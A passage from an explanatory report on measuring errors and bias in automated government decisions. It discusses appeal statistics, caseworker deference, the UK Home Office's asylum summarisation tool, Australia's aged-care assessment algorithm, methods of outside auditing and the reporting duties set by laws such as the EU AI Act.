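Suppose the agency makes the appeal form longer and stops offering telephone hearings. Appeals fall from 3,000 to 1,000, and successful ones from 1,200 to 400. The agency still wrongly refuses 3,600 people, but now 3,200 of them get no correction. If it writes clearer refusal letters instead, appeals might rise to 6,000 and successful ones to 1,800. The success rate would fall from 40 to 30 per cent even though the agency would be correcting more of its errors.

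A fall in appeals is some evidence of improvement if the letters, the deadline, the help available and the mix of claimants have all stayed the same. The agency can also test the manager's argument that few appeals mean a sound system, because its audit includes people who did not appeal. A typical sample of 600 refusals contains 60 people who appealed and 540 who did not. On the figures above, auditors would find about 48 entitled claimants among the 540, whereas they should find almost none if the manager were right.

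Complaints share this weakness as a measure of error, but they reveal rare faults better than audits do. Suppose an update makes the network refuse all 100 people a year who have a certain uncommon condition. An audit of 600 refusals would include about two of theirs, too few to stand out. If ten of them complain, someone who reads the ten files together could find the fault in an afternoon. For this to happen, the agency has to sort complaints by condition, office and model version, and send them to someone who can investigate the network. A complaints team that only replies to each letter will probably miss the pattern.

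### Why a caseworker's agreement is weak evidence

The manager can also point out that a caseworker signs every refusal. Suppose caseworkers sign 970 of every 1,000 refusals the network proposes and override the other 30. This 97 per cent agreement could mean that caseworkers judged nearly all the refusals correct, but it could equally mean that they sign almost everything unread.

The audit helps separate these possibilities. If 12 per cent of the signed refusals are wrong, the caseworkers missed about 116 wrongful refusals. Even if all 30 overrides were correct, the caseworkers caught only 30 of 146 wrongful refusals, or about a fifth.

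Careful caseworkers may miss errors too. They may have the same incomplete record as the network, and once they know its proposed answer, they may more readily notice evidence that supports it. The office can make missed errors more likely if it requires a written reason for every override but not for approvals.

Officials do not always defer to a model, however. In the job-programme pilot that Liu, Raji and colleagues describe, caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations. An agency therefore has to measure deference among its own staff, and a small experiment can do this. It takes difficult files in which a full examination has already shown that the claimant was entitled, and gives them to caseworkers with correct advice, wrong advice or no advice, chosen by lot. Suppose the caseworkers then wrongly refuse:

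- 10 per cent of the files without advice
- 4 per cent of the files with correct advice
- 60 per cent of the files with wrong advice

In this invented case, caseworkers defer heavily, but the network's advice still helps if it is wrong in fewer than about 11 per cent of such files. Deference is most harmful where the network is least reliable. An agency might therefore show caseworkers the network's answer for most claims but withhold it for the types of claim in which audits have found many errors.

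### Blind second decisions and planted errors

Caseworkers who know they are in an experiment may take more care than usual. To measure review in ordinary work, the agency can use *blind second decisions*, in which a caseworker decides a live claim without seeing the network's answer. Suppose the agency randomly splits 400 proposed refusals into two equal groups. Caseworkers who can see the network's answer agree with it in 194 of 200 files (97 per cent), and caseworkers who cannot see it reach the same answer in 170 of 200 (85 per cent). The difference of 12 percentage points is an estimate of how much agreement comes from seeing the answer, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way.

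The blind caseworkers need the original documents, because a score or summary written by the model could reveal its decision. As in the audit, the sample should also include some granted claims. Either the network or the caseworker could be wrong in each of the 30 disagreements, so assessors should settle those claims before the agency sends a letter. The 170 agreements may also include errors that caseworkers and the network share. A blind second decision takes less staff time than a full audit, because one caseworker can make it in the usual time, but it is a better measure of whether reviewers judge independently of the network than of whether decisions are correct.

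*Planted errors* test whether caseworkers catch mistakes. The agency puts files with a known answer into the normal queue, attaches a wrong proposal to refuse to each one, and counts how many of these proposals the caseworkers override. If they catch 20 out of 100, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the catch rate is about 12 to 28 per cent. The agency should also plant correct proposals to refuse, because otherwise a caseworker who overrode everything would get a perfect score.

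Planted errors have to be about as hard to spot as real ones. The agency can use the 72 wrongful refusals from the audit, but a caseworker missed every one of them, so they are harder to spot than average and should be mixed with errors that caseworkers caught. The agency should also tell staff that the queue contains test files, without saying which, and make sure the system cannot send letters about them.

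The results can show whether a change in working practice is worth its cost. If giving caseworkers more time raised the share of real errors they catch from 20 to 60 per cent, wrongful refusals would fall from 3,600 to 1,800 a year.

### The Home Office's asylum summaries

The UK Home Office uses two tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4o in asylum casework. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses applicants' interview transcripts. Asylum Policy Search is a chat tool that lets caseworkers ask questions about the department's country policy information, and all caseworkers have had access to it since July 2025. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026) examines how the Home Office tests and checks the tools. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, but it drew its findings from ministers' answers to MPs, two ministerial letters and six responses to freedom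 of information requests.

The Home Office published its own evaluation of the summarisation pilot in April 2025. Open Rights Group reports that 9 per cent of the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete, and the Home Office had to remove them from the pilot. Twenty-three per cent of the caseworkers were not fully confident in the summaries. All asylum caseworkers nevertheless received the tool from April 2026. Between April and July, the department's experts checked 0.3 per cent of the tool's summaries. Open Rights Group reports that the error rate in such spot checks was higher than in the pilot.

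The government justifies the tool on grounds of efficiency. If caseworkers spend less time on transcripts, applicants may get an answer sooner, and delay harms people who are waiting to learn whether they are safe. The tool also only summarises evidence, and decision-makers still decide the claim. The pilot results can be read in the government's favour too, since 91 per cent of the summaries remained in use and most caseworkers were confident in them. Caseworkers presumably leave things out of their own notes as well, so the 9 per cent does not by itself show that the tool is worse than the practice it replaces.

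But a caseworker's confidence is poor evidence about omissions, because someone who reads only the summary cannot know what is missing from it. The pilot may also overstate how well the tool would perform in live use, where nobody removes a bad summary unless someone notices it. If the Home Office measured the time saved and the caseworkers' confidence on the summaries that remained, its results exclude the tool's worst output.

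How much can be learned from checking 0.3 per cent of the summaries depends on how many there were and how the experts chose them. If the tool had produced 10,000 summaries, the experts would have checked 30. Finding three errors among those 30 would be consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 2 to 27 per cent, so the checks could not show whether live use was worse than the pilot. If the tool had produced a million summaries, the experts would have checked 3,000, which is plenty. Either way, the checks would not protect applicants whose summaries nobody examined.

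A missing fact is harder to catch than a false one. Suppose an applicant says in her interview that police searched her brother's house after she fled, and the summary leaves this out. The caseworker sees no sign that anyone is still looking for her and refuses the claim. A senior official compares the refusal letter with the summary and finds that they match. A false statement might contradict something else in the file, but nothing in the letter or the summary shows that something is missing. Only someone who reads the transcript can find the omission, and the tool is supposed to reduce that reading.

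The applicant would also struggle to find the mistake. According to Open Rights Group, the Home Office does not tell applicants when it uses AI to summarise their cases, so they do not know there is a summary to complain about. If an applicant wins on appeal after repeating what she said about the search, the Home Office may never trace the original mistake to the summary.

Omissions also cause wrong decisions when people write the records. In Australia, private employment services recommend financial penalties for people on benefits. ACOSS's *Employment services are failing and need radical overhaul* (2025), a statement by a welfare advocacy group, describes a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. He found that providers had failed to record people's full circumstances, which led to wrongful suspensions and cancellations. Officials or reviewers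 later overturned more than half of the recommended penalties. If every recommendation was reviewed, that share measures how often the two stages disagreed. If recommendations were reviewed only when people contested them, the share has the same problem as the agency's 40 per cent.

The Home Office could measure omissions by having experts compare the transcripts and summaries of 500 randomly chosen interviews, without knowing the decisions. If they found important errors in 9 per cent, the margin of error would be about 2.5 points either way. Two groups of caseworkers could then decide the same claims, one using the transcripts and the other the summaries, to show how often the summary changes the result. Including summaries that caseworkers wrote themselves would provide the missing comparison between human and automated summaries. Open Rights Group wants an independent evaluation of accuracy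 in live use, and says the Home Office has no plans for one. It also reports that official accounts of training and testing contradict one another, and that the department has refused to release the prompts that control the summaries.

### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

Since November 2025, Australia's federal health department has used the Integrated Assessment Tool to decide how much help older people receive at home. An assessor interviews the person and enters answers about health, mobility and circumstances, but cannot change the tool's result. According to Socialmag (2026), a French news site, two algorithms use these answers to set the level of funding and the person's priority in the queue.

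ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system*, a page by the national audit office, describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm, so it is not a neural network. Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law include an internal email from October 2025, in which an official wrote that outside experts could examine the tool because "it is not a black box model". The official acknowledged in the same email that the published rules left out the regression equations in the algorithm's final layer. Outsiders were unable to check the tool mainly because the department had not published enough about it, rather than because it was too complex.

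Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that early guidance had promised assessors the power to override the algorithm, but the department removed it before launch. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* adds that officials decided this in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. The department's instructions required assessors to accept the result for ongoing home support. They could override it only to recommend certain other services, such as residential or end-of-life care, and had to give a reason. The department also planned to monitor overrides for breaches of its guidance. A low override rate would therefore show that assessors followed these rules, whether or not they agreed with the algorithm.

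In its briefing, the department defended the rule as a way to give people with similar needs the same funding, which it said data from more than 22,000 assessments made possible. The argument has some force, because assessors do differ in their judgement. But a consistent tool can be wrong about the same condition every time, and the department could have kept its rule and still learned where assessors disagreed with the tool. Before seeing the result, each assessor could record the level she would have chosen, without affecting the person's funding. If many assessors disagreed with the tool about one condition, the department could then investigate.

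The trial data give little support for removing the assessors' discretion. The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data from the 22,002 trial assessments in 2023. The consultants considered only whether the data were fit for building a classification system, mainly one that would operate alongside people's funding decisions. They said it was outside their scope to examine whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. They also found that under 3 per cent of participants had completed certain specialised questionnaires, such as the one on depression, probably because the rest did not meet the criteria for them.

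Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* raises another concern, that the error rates of the tool's 11 clinical measures compound when assessors use them together. If each measure were right 95 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right only 57 per cent of the time. The danger is smaller than this figure suggests, because most people do not need every measure and a small error may not change their funding level. Still, validating each measure separately does not validate the combined result.

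### Review requests and complaints about the tool

Liao reports 989 requests for review since November 2025, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. If the 989 requests cover the seven months to early June, as the article seems to imply, the monthly rate rose about tenfold. This increase is a good reason to investigate, but publicity and a new benefit scheme could also have increased the number of requests.

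By early June, the department had finished 606 of the reviews. It confirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew 215 requests, 102 had no legal standing, and the remaining 65 are unexplained. None of the following percentages is an error rate. The department changed or set aside 22 per cent of the decisions in the finished reviews, or 59 per cent if only the reviews that ended in a confirmation or a change count. A minister could instead emphasise that fewer than one person in a hundred asked for a review, assuming assessments continued at the 2024–25 rate of more than 200,000 a year.

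The reviews may also miss faults in the algorithm itself. The legal rules set the criteria for each level, so a reviewer who has to apply the same criteria can correct an assessor's wrong answer, but would have to confirm the decision if the formula gave the wrong level for a correct answer. People must also apply in writing within 28 days, although many of them are frail. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) raised the question of whether the routes to review were accessible and effective. Some people never get the chance to use them. More than 6,400 older Australians died while waiting for their funding, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, though this figure does not show how many the algorithm had placed too low in the queue.

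Complaints did expose at least one fault. The tool repeatedly failed to recognise how urgently people with motor neurone disease, which is rare and progresses quickly, needed help. In June the government gave them a separate priority route. Other reports are harder to interpret. HelloCare (2026) mentions a provider whose rate of rejected assessments rose from almost zero to 38 per cent. The tool, the provider's clients or both could have caused the rise.

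### The Ombudsman's report and the response

The Ombudsman began investigating in April 2026. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that critics objected at the time that he was examining complaints about the tool and not the algorithm itself. His report, published on 26 October, concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but he said it was not yet clear whether experts could use that information to reproduce people's results.

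He also criticised the evidence for the tool. The department cited the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, but he replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that the department had not checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. That matters even if the algorithm is sound, because its results depend on the answers assessors enter. According to Socialmag, the department had also made too little use of complaints to detect faults. One complaint came from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease, who faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

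According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman neither checked the clinical accuracy of the algorithm's results nor measured its error rate. Orange City Life reports his concern that many outcomes were inappropriate, but "many" is not an estimate of a rate. His findings are strong evidence that the department could not show that its tool worked, but they do not establish whether the tool underestimates the needs of one person in 50 or one in five.

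He recommended changing the law so that officials could replace a result that was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department "noted" this recommendation but did not accept it, and pointed to a narrower process for referring complex cases. The government also plans a review route for exceptional circumstances from January 2027, and has commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of that year. The responsible ministers said they had heard that the system "isn't always getting it right". The independent review could supply the missing error rate if it includes a random audit by clinicians.

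A Senate committee later went further than the government. Its interim report made 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms at the point of assessment, Head Topics reports. Senators from the governing Labor party reserved their comments for the final report, and the committee extended its inquiry until November 2027. Such an override would help people who cannot manage a review, since they would not have to ask for one. It would also give the department a record of where its assessors disagree with the algorithms, provided the department does not discourage them from overriding them.

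## Testing a system from outside

The Ombudsman doubted whether outside experts could reproduce people's aged-care results from what Australia's health department had published. Few suppliers publish even that much, so how well outsiders can check a system depends mainly on the access its supplier and deployer allow.

### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What an auditor can do with it | What the auditor still cannot find out |
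|---|---|---|
| Public results only | Compare refusal and appeal rates, for the groups and years that the organisation chose to publish | Whether the counts are complete, or how the system treats similar people |
| Submitting cases | Change one fact and see whether the answer changes, or try kinds of case that have not come up yet | How the system has treated its real applicants, and what officials did with its answers |
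| Decision records | Compare decisions about real people by group, office and date, and draw cases for a random audit | How the system would handle a new kind of case |
| The model itself | Search for failures using the network's own calculations, and examine its internal activity | How many people it has affected, without the records as well |

Anyone with the published totals can work out how many people the benefits agency refused last year, but an auditor could not get that number from the network's weights, even with all of them. The table does not show whether any refusal was right, because checking that requires deciding the claim again in full.

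Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, also consider access to the training data, the training procedure and the design of the untrained model. With this access, an auditor can find bad choices by the builders. For example, Facebook once weighted emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes when ranking posts, and its own data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had read the training procedure might have questioned that weighting earlier. But the same data and procedure can produce models that behave quite differently, so Cen and Alur conclude that auditors must at least be able to submit cases to the finished model.

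### Whether submitting cases is enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors usually need to do more than send a system inputs and see its outputs. A system can receive far more different inputs than anyone could try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss rare failures. They also cannot test the parts of a system separately, for instance to learn whether the model or a filter around it blocked an answer. A system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. A list of bad answers is also little help to the people who have to fix the model.

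An auditor with access to the model itself can calculate which changes to an input would change the output most, and use this to search for failures instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. An auditor who can only submit questions can find examples of pandering but cannot rule it out. If a classifier could not work out a user's politics from the model's internal activity, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not pander. An auditor could use the same method to check whether the benefits network carries information about group B. If it does, the result would be harder to interpret, because a network can carry such information without using it.

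mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on the blog of Cathy O'Neil, who runs an algorithmic auditing company, rejects each of these criticisms. O'Neil argues that an auditor's job is to find out whether a system is treating people badly, and that finding the cause is a job for someone else. An auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a reason to find repairable problems. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, she does not care what its reasoning looks like.

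Casper and colleagues, however, use "black-box audit" to mean submitting cases to a system, whereas O'Neil uses it to mean studying all the historical records she can get to see how the system treated actual people. Her argument therefore supports access to decision records more than it supports test cases. For a network that decides 100,000 similar claims a year, auditors could probably use such records to answer most of the questions that matter to claimants. The records are less useful for a general-purpose model, because its next user may ask for something nobody has asked for before, so the case for deeper access is much stronger there.

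### One name changed in 1,000 claims

An auditor who can submit cases but has no records can still run a *paired test*. Social scientists used this method on employers long before anyone used it on software. *AI Auditing and the Access Question* (Cen and Alur) describes a study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks than otherwise identical résumés with African-American-sounding names.

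Suppose the benefits agency is considering a language model that reads the whole claim form, including the claimant's name. The auditor prepares 1,000 realistic claims and makes two versions of each, identical except that one has a name common in group A and the other has a name common in group B. She submits all 2,000 in random order, then compares the answers within each pair.

| | Group B name: refused | Group B name: granted |
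|---|---|---|
| **Group A name: refused** | 290 | 10 |
| **Group A name: granted** | 30 | 670 |

The model gave both versions the same answer in 960 pairs. In the other 40, the name went with a different decision, 30 times against group B and 10 times against group A. If names favoured neither group, each of these 40 disagreements would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin, and the auditor would expect about 20 each way. McNemar's test measures how far the result is from an even split:

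(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10

A value at least this large would occur by chance about twice in 1,000 such tests (p ≈ 0.002), so the auditor can be fairly confident that the model is harsher on group B names.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. The model refused 32 per cent of the claims with group B names and 30 per cent of those with group A names. If those figures had come from 2,000 unrelated claims, the 2-point gap could easily have been chance (p ≈ 0.33). With pairs, the 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from 0.8 to 3.2 points. If the test claims resemble real ones, a 2-point gap would mean about 400 extra refusals a year among group B's 20,000 claims.

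A language model may also give different answers to the same form, so the auditor should submit some pairs of identical forms. If 1,000 identical pairs produced 20 disagreements, she would expect randomness to cause about ten in each direction. Randomness could then explain all ten disagreements against group A, but only about ten of the 30 against group B.

### What a paired test misses

The agency's current network never receives claimants' names or groups. An auditor could therefore test a million pairs of claims that differ only in name and group without finding one pair in which the decisions differ, even though entitled claimants in group B are about 2.6 times as likely to be refused as those in group A. The network may be responding to facts that are more common in group B, such as a postcode, a gap in employment or a short medical report.

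The auditor could change those facts too, but a different decision would then be harder to interpret. If she changes only the postcode, a different decision is hard to justify, because where someone lives has nothing to do with whether they are disabled. But if she shortens the medical report, she changes the evidence, and the model might be right to decide differently.

A system can also harm one group more than another because the groups send different kinds of claims. If it wrongly refuses chronic pain claims more often than other claims, whoever sends them, and group B sends more of them, group B will suffer more wrongful refusals. A paired test on names would not detect this, but having assessors re-decide a sample from the decision records would reveal it.

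The choice of test claims also affects the number of disagreements. Changing the name will rarely reverse the decision on a very strong or very weak claim, so an auditor who writes mostly borderline claims will find many more disagreements than one who writes mostly clear ones. An auditor can estimate how often names change decisions in practice only if she starts from a random sample of real claims.

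Unrealistic pairs can make a model seem more or less biased than it is. If an auditor changes "male" to "female" on the record of a man with prostate cancer, she creates a patient unlike any in the training data, and the model's output may not show how it treats real women. A name may suggest a person's age or social class as well as their group, so the auditor can use several names for each group. She can also mix some of her altered claims with real ones and ask experienced caseworkers to pick out the fakes. She should discard any that they spot easily.

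### Audits with few queries

An outside auditor may have to pay for each case she submits, or may face a limit on the number. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the number of cases needed to measure the difference in AUC between two groups. AUC reflects how well the model ranks cases.

The method starts with a small sample of the audited model's answers. The researchers train two much smaller models to approximately reproduce those answers, one with the largest possible gap between the groups and the other with the smallest. These two gaps give a range of plausible values. The researchers next submit the cases on which the two small models disagree most, because the answers should narrow the range fastest. They repeat these steps until the range is narrow enough, then take its midpoint as the estimate.

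They tested the method on an abusive-comment classifier that they had deliberately biased, and on OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4.1-mini, which had to infer people's occupations from short biographies. The table compares the method with ordinary random sampling that keeps the groups in proportion.

| Audited model | Average error allowed | Queries with the new method | Queries with random sampling |
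|---|---|---|---|
| Biased comment classifier | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Biased comment classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The 41-fold saving in the first row comes from a model with a large, planted gap of about 0.14. For GPT-4.1-mini, the saving was about fivefold at the stricter tolerance and small at the looser one. On this model, the new method did worse than random sampling for the first 100 or so queries. The model's true gap was only 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap.

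The researchers knew the right answer, so they could count queries until the average error fell below the target. A real auditor would have to rely on the range between the two small models. That range contained the true gap more than 95 per cent of the time for the comment classifier, but less often for GPT-4.1-mini. Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating it as a guarantee when the small models differ in design from the audited one. They also stress that a result applies only to the measure, cases and time tested.

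The method would save the benefits agency less than the table suggests. It requires the correct answer and the group for every case in the pool, and each pool in these tests had about 50,000 cases. The agency can run a claim through the network for almost nothing, but it needs two assessors to establish whether the claimant was entitled. The method suits an outsider who already has a large set of cases with known answers and pays for each query.

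### Audits shared among several parties

Several organisations may each hold a few suitable cases that they cannot pass on, such as medical files. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each organisation submit its own cases to the system and share only four numbers: how many cases it submitted from each of two groups, and how many in each group received the decision of interest. The auditors add up the counts and calculate each group's rate from the totals.

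Averaging each auditor's own estimate of the gap would not work. For example, one charity might help people with straightforward claims, while another helps people with difficult ones.

| | Group A refused | Group B refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First charity | 180 of 900 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0 points |
| Second charity | 50 of 100 (50%) | 450 of 900 (50%) | 0 points |
| Added together | 230 of 1,000 (23%) | 470 of 1,000 (47%) | 24 points |

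Each charity would report that the system treats the groups alike, and averaging their reports would give the same result. The combined counts give the true difference in refusal rates among all 2,000 people, but not the reason for it. Here the whole difference comes from group B having more of the difficult claims.

The researchers divided a collection of online comments among 20 simulated auditors, and a language model decided which comments were toxic. When all the auditors had a similar mix of comments, their separate estimates of the gap mostly fell within a range of 14 percentage points. When the mixes were very different, the range grew to 181 points, and many auditors concluded that the model favoured the wrong group. Combining the auditors' counts gave the answer that one auditor with all the comments would have obtained, however the comments were divided.

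The experiments measured how often models made a given decision, not how often they were wrong. One model labelled 43.6 per cent of comments mentioning Muslims as toxic, compared with 20.8 per cent of those mentioning Christians. The difference may be partly because people write more abuse about Muslims. Biswas and colleagues note that auditors can also use the method to compare error rates if they know the correct answers.

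The auditors have to trust one another's counts, since nobody else sees the cases. The researchers therefore had them report in rounds and gave less weight to any auditor whose figures changed in ways that random sampling would not explain. In simulations with 20 honest auditors and up to 19 dishonest ones, this cut the average error on a set of biographies from about 16 points to 3.

### Checking that the tested system is the one in use

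Cen and Alur treat a model's answers to an auditor's queries as faithful to how it would behave in practice. This is true only if the auditor tests the same system that decides real cases. The supplier might by mistake connect the auditor to a newer version, or to one with a different threshold. Casper and colleagues also warn that developers who know about the tests can adjust a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

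The auditor can rerun past cases to check whether the system she has been given is the one that made the agency's decisions. If the agency saved each claim's inputs and score, she might choose 300 past claims at random, submit the saved inputs and compare the scores. The same network should return the same scores, apart from rounding. If all 300 match, she can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the recorded decisions would fail to match. In a year of 100,000 claims, up to about 1,000 decisions could still have come from another version, so she should draw extra cases from any office or period that seems unusual.

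The auditor can't expect a language model to reproduce every recorded decision exactly, but can run each claim several times and check how often the model gives the recorded answer. If the model refuses a claim in 19 of 20 runs but the record shows that it was granted, that single claim proves little, though a few dozen like it would be hard to explain by chance.

Mismatches often have innocent causes, such as an update halfway through the year. Sorting the mismatches by date will usually reveal such an update. The records may also be incomplete, which is a more awkward problem. To test for this, the auditor needs evidence from another source. She can collect refusal letters from claimants or their lawyers and look for each one in the agency's log. She can also compare the number of grants in the log with the number of people the agency pays.

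The supplier can also *commit* to a version before the auditor chooses her cases by giving her a short fingerprint, computed from the model file by a standard method. Changing even one weight would produce a different fingerprint, so the supplier cannot quietly substitute another file later. The commitment should also cover the threshold, any prompt and the software that turns forms into records, since a change to any of these can alter a decision. A matching fingerprint shows only that the file has stayed the same, so the auditor still has to rerun past claims to find out whether that file made the decisions. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, she also needs some assurance that the supplier loaded the file it committed to.

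*Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (Pinacho-Davidson, 2026) proposes verifiable logs and digitally signed reports for applications built on language models whose suppliers disclose little. A signature makes later tampering with a report easy to detect, but it does not show that the report was accurate when signed.

### Analyses that the data holder runs

When an organisation cannot or will not hand over its records, the auditor can write the analysis and have the organisation run it and return the totals. Amsterdam's officials ran an analysis this way for the reporters who investigated Smart Check. O'Neil writes on mathbabe that some of her clients also follow her instructions instead of giving her the data.

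The auditor has to write a program for data she has not seen, so mistakes are easy to make. Her program might treat a blank field as a zero and count everyone with a missing date of birth as very old. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement that helps, in which the auditor develops her tests on a mock version of the model and data, then submits them to run on the real ones. The mock data should include the same blanks, odd codes and duplicates as the real records, or the program may work on the mock data and fail on the real records.

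She also has to trust that the organisation ran her program unaltered on all the relevant records and returned everything it produced. One easy check is that the refusals for groups A and B should add up to 30,000, and so should the refusals for all the offices. She can also ask for some totals that she already knows from another source, without saying which ones she knows. These checks are good at catching carelessness, but a determined organisation could still produce false figures that add up. Where much depends on the answer, an independent person should watch the program run or repeat it on the same records.

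The auditor could also go to the data. Casper and colleagues suggest secure rooms on the developer's premises, where auditors could examine a model without taking a copy away. They compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear sites. They also describe remote connections that would let an auditor run analyses on a model without being able to copy its weights. Either way, she depends less on the organisation's staff, though she still sees only the system and records they show her.

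### What an audit report should disclose

Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditors had and what methods they used. An audit that found "no evidence of bias" could have tested 1,000 pairs or only 50. If a changed name reverses 4 per cent of decisions, as in the example above, 50 pairs would produce about two disagreements, too few to show a pattern. An audit report should therefore give the counts, here 30 and 10 out of 1,000, and the margin of error.

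It should also explain where the cases came from. New York City's rules for audits of hiring software are a useful model. As Cen and Alur describe them, auditors must normally use historical data, and if they use test data instead, the published summary must explain why they did so and how they obtained it. They may leave out some of the historical data, such as a particular period, but must disclose this. The rules do not specify whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring process, so a careful auditor would state which one she examined. For the benefits agency, that means stating whether the results describe the network's proposals or the decisions that caseworkers signed.

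A verdict of "pass" or "fail" also depends on what the auditor assumed at the start. Suppose a regulator tolerates a gap of up to 2 points between the two sets of names. The interval in the example runs from 0.8 to 3.2 points, so the evidence does not establish whether the gap is above or below the limit. The model passes if the auditor presumes that a system complies until the evidence shows otherwise, but fails on the same 1,000 pairs if she presumes the opposite. Cen and Alur compare this choice to the burden of proof in law, and point out that a supplier has little reason to hand over evidence when the burden is on the auditor.

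The auditor should state which version of the system she tested and on what dates, how she confirmed that this version was in use, and which figures the organisation calculated for her. She should list every comparison she planned and every one she ran, including those that found nothing. She should also disclose who paid for the audit, and whether the funder could change the report or stop her from publishing it.

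## What the law requires organisations and states to monitor

An outside auditor needs records and access that an organisation may not want to provide, so it matters what the law requires the organisation to produce. A duty to *document* requires it to write down what its system is for, who oversees it and what could go wrong. A duty to *explain* requires it to tell a person why a decision went against her. A duty to *measure results* requires it to find out how often its decisions are wrong, and for whom. The benefits agency could meet the first two duties without re-deciding any claims, but to measure results it would need something like its audit of 600 refusals.

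### Who measures what, and what follows

The EU's AI Act covers public and private organisations, and its strictest rules apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those used for benefits, credit, recruitment and asylum. US federal agencies follow M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Employers in New York City follow Local Law 144 on hiring software. Canada's federal departments follow the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, and British departments publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard.

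| Regime | Who must measure or assess | What | How often | Who sees the result | What follows from a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The supplier, partly with deployers' data; deployers also monitor use | Performance and continued compliance | Throughout the system's life, under the supplier's plan | Mainly the authorities | Correction, suspension if the system presents a risk, possible fines |
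| US memorandum M-25-21 | The federal agency | Performance and adverse effects | Before use and periodically afterwards | The agency and OMB; the public sees an inventory and summaries of waivers | The agency must stop a use that does not meet the minimum practices |
| New York City Local Law 144 | An independent auditor | Selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity | Every year | The public, in a summary | Nothing automatic; fines are for a missing audit or notice |
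| Canada's directive | The federal department | Likely impact before launch, outcomes afterwards | Before launch and on a schedule | The public sees the impact assessment and information on effectiveness | No fixed consequence |
| UK transparency standard | The department that uses the tool | A description of the tool, including its performance | On publication, with updates | The public | No fixed consequence |

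None of these regimes sets a maximum error rate. New York City prescribes the most exact calculation, but it counts decisions, not mistakes.

### When the EU's rules start

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including the benefits agency's, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. As of December 2026, no deployer has to meet the Act's main duties for high-risk systems.

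Organisations with older systems have longer to comply. If a supplier first sold a system before the relevant date, the Act's rules apply to it only after a significant change in its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The date of first sale is when the supplier sold the first unit of that type and model, so an agency could buy an unchanged 2027 product in 2029 and still have until August 2030.

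A private bank with an old credit-scoring model has no final deadline to comply. If retraining counts as a significant change in design, the bank has a reason not to retrain the model when it drifts.

### What deployers must do

According to *Article 26* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, deployers must follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, and monitor how the system operates. They must also tell people when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. If a deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk, for instance to fundamental rights, it must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay.

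The duty to suspend is strong, but it depends on what the deployer knows, so an agency that never audits its refusals may never have a reason to suspend its network. The Act also ties monitoring to the supplier's instructions. If these cover only missing data and unusual scores, the agency could follow them exactly without looking for wrongful refusals.

Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* applies this duty to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Most private employers that screen job applicants are therefore exempt, although the Act classifies hiring systems as high-risk.

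The assessment has to describe:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints

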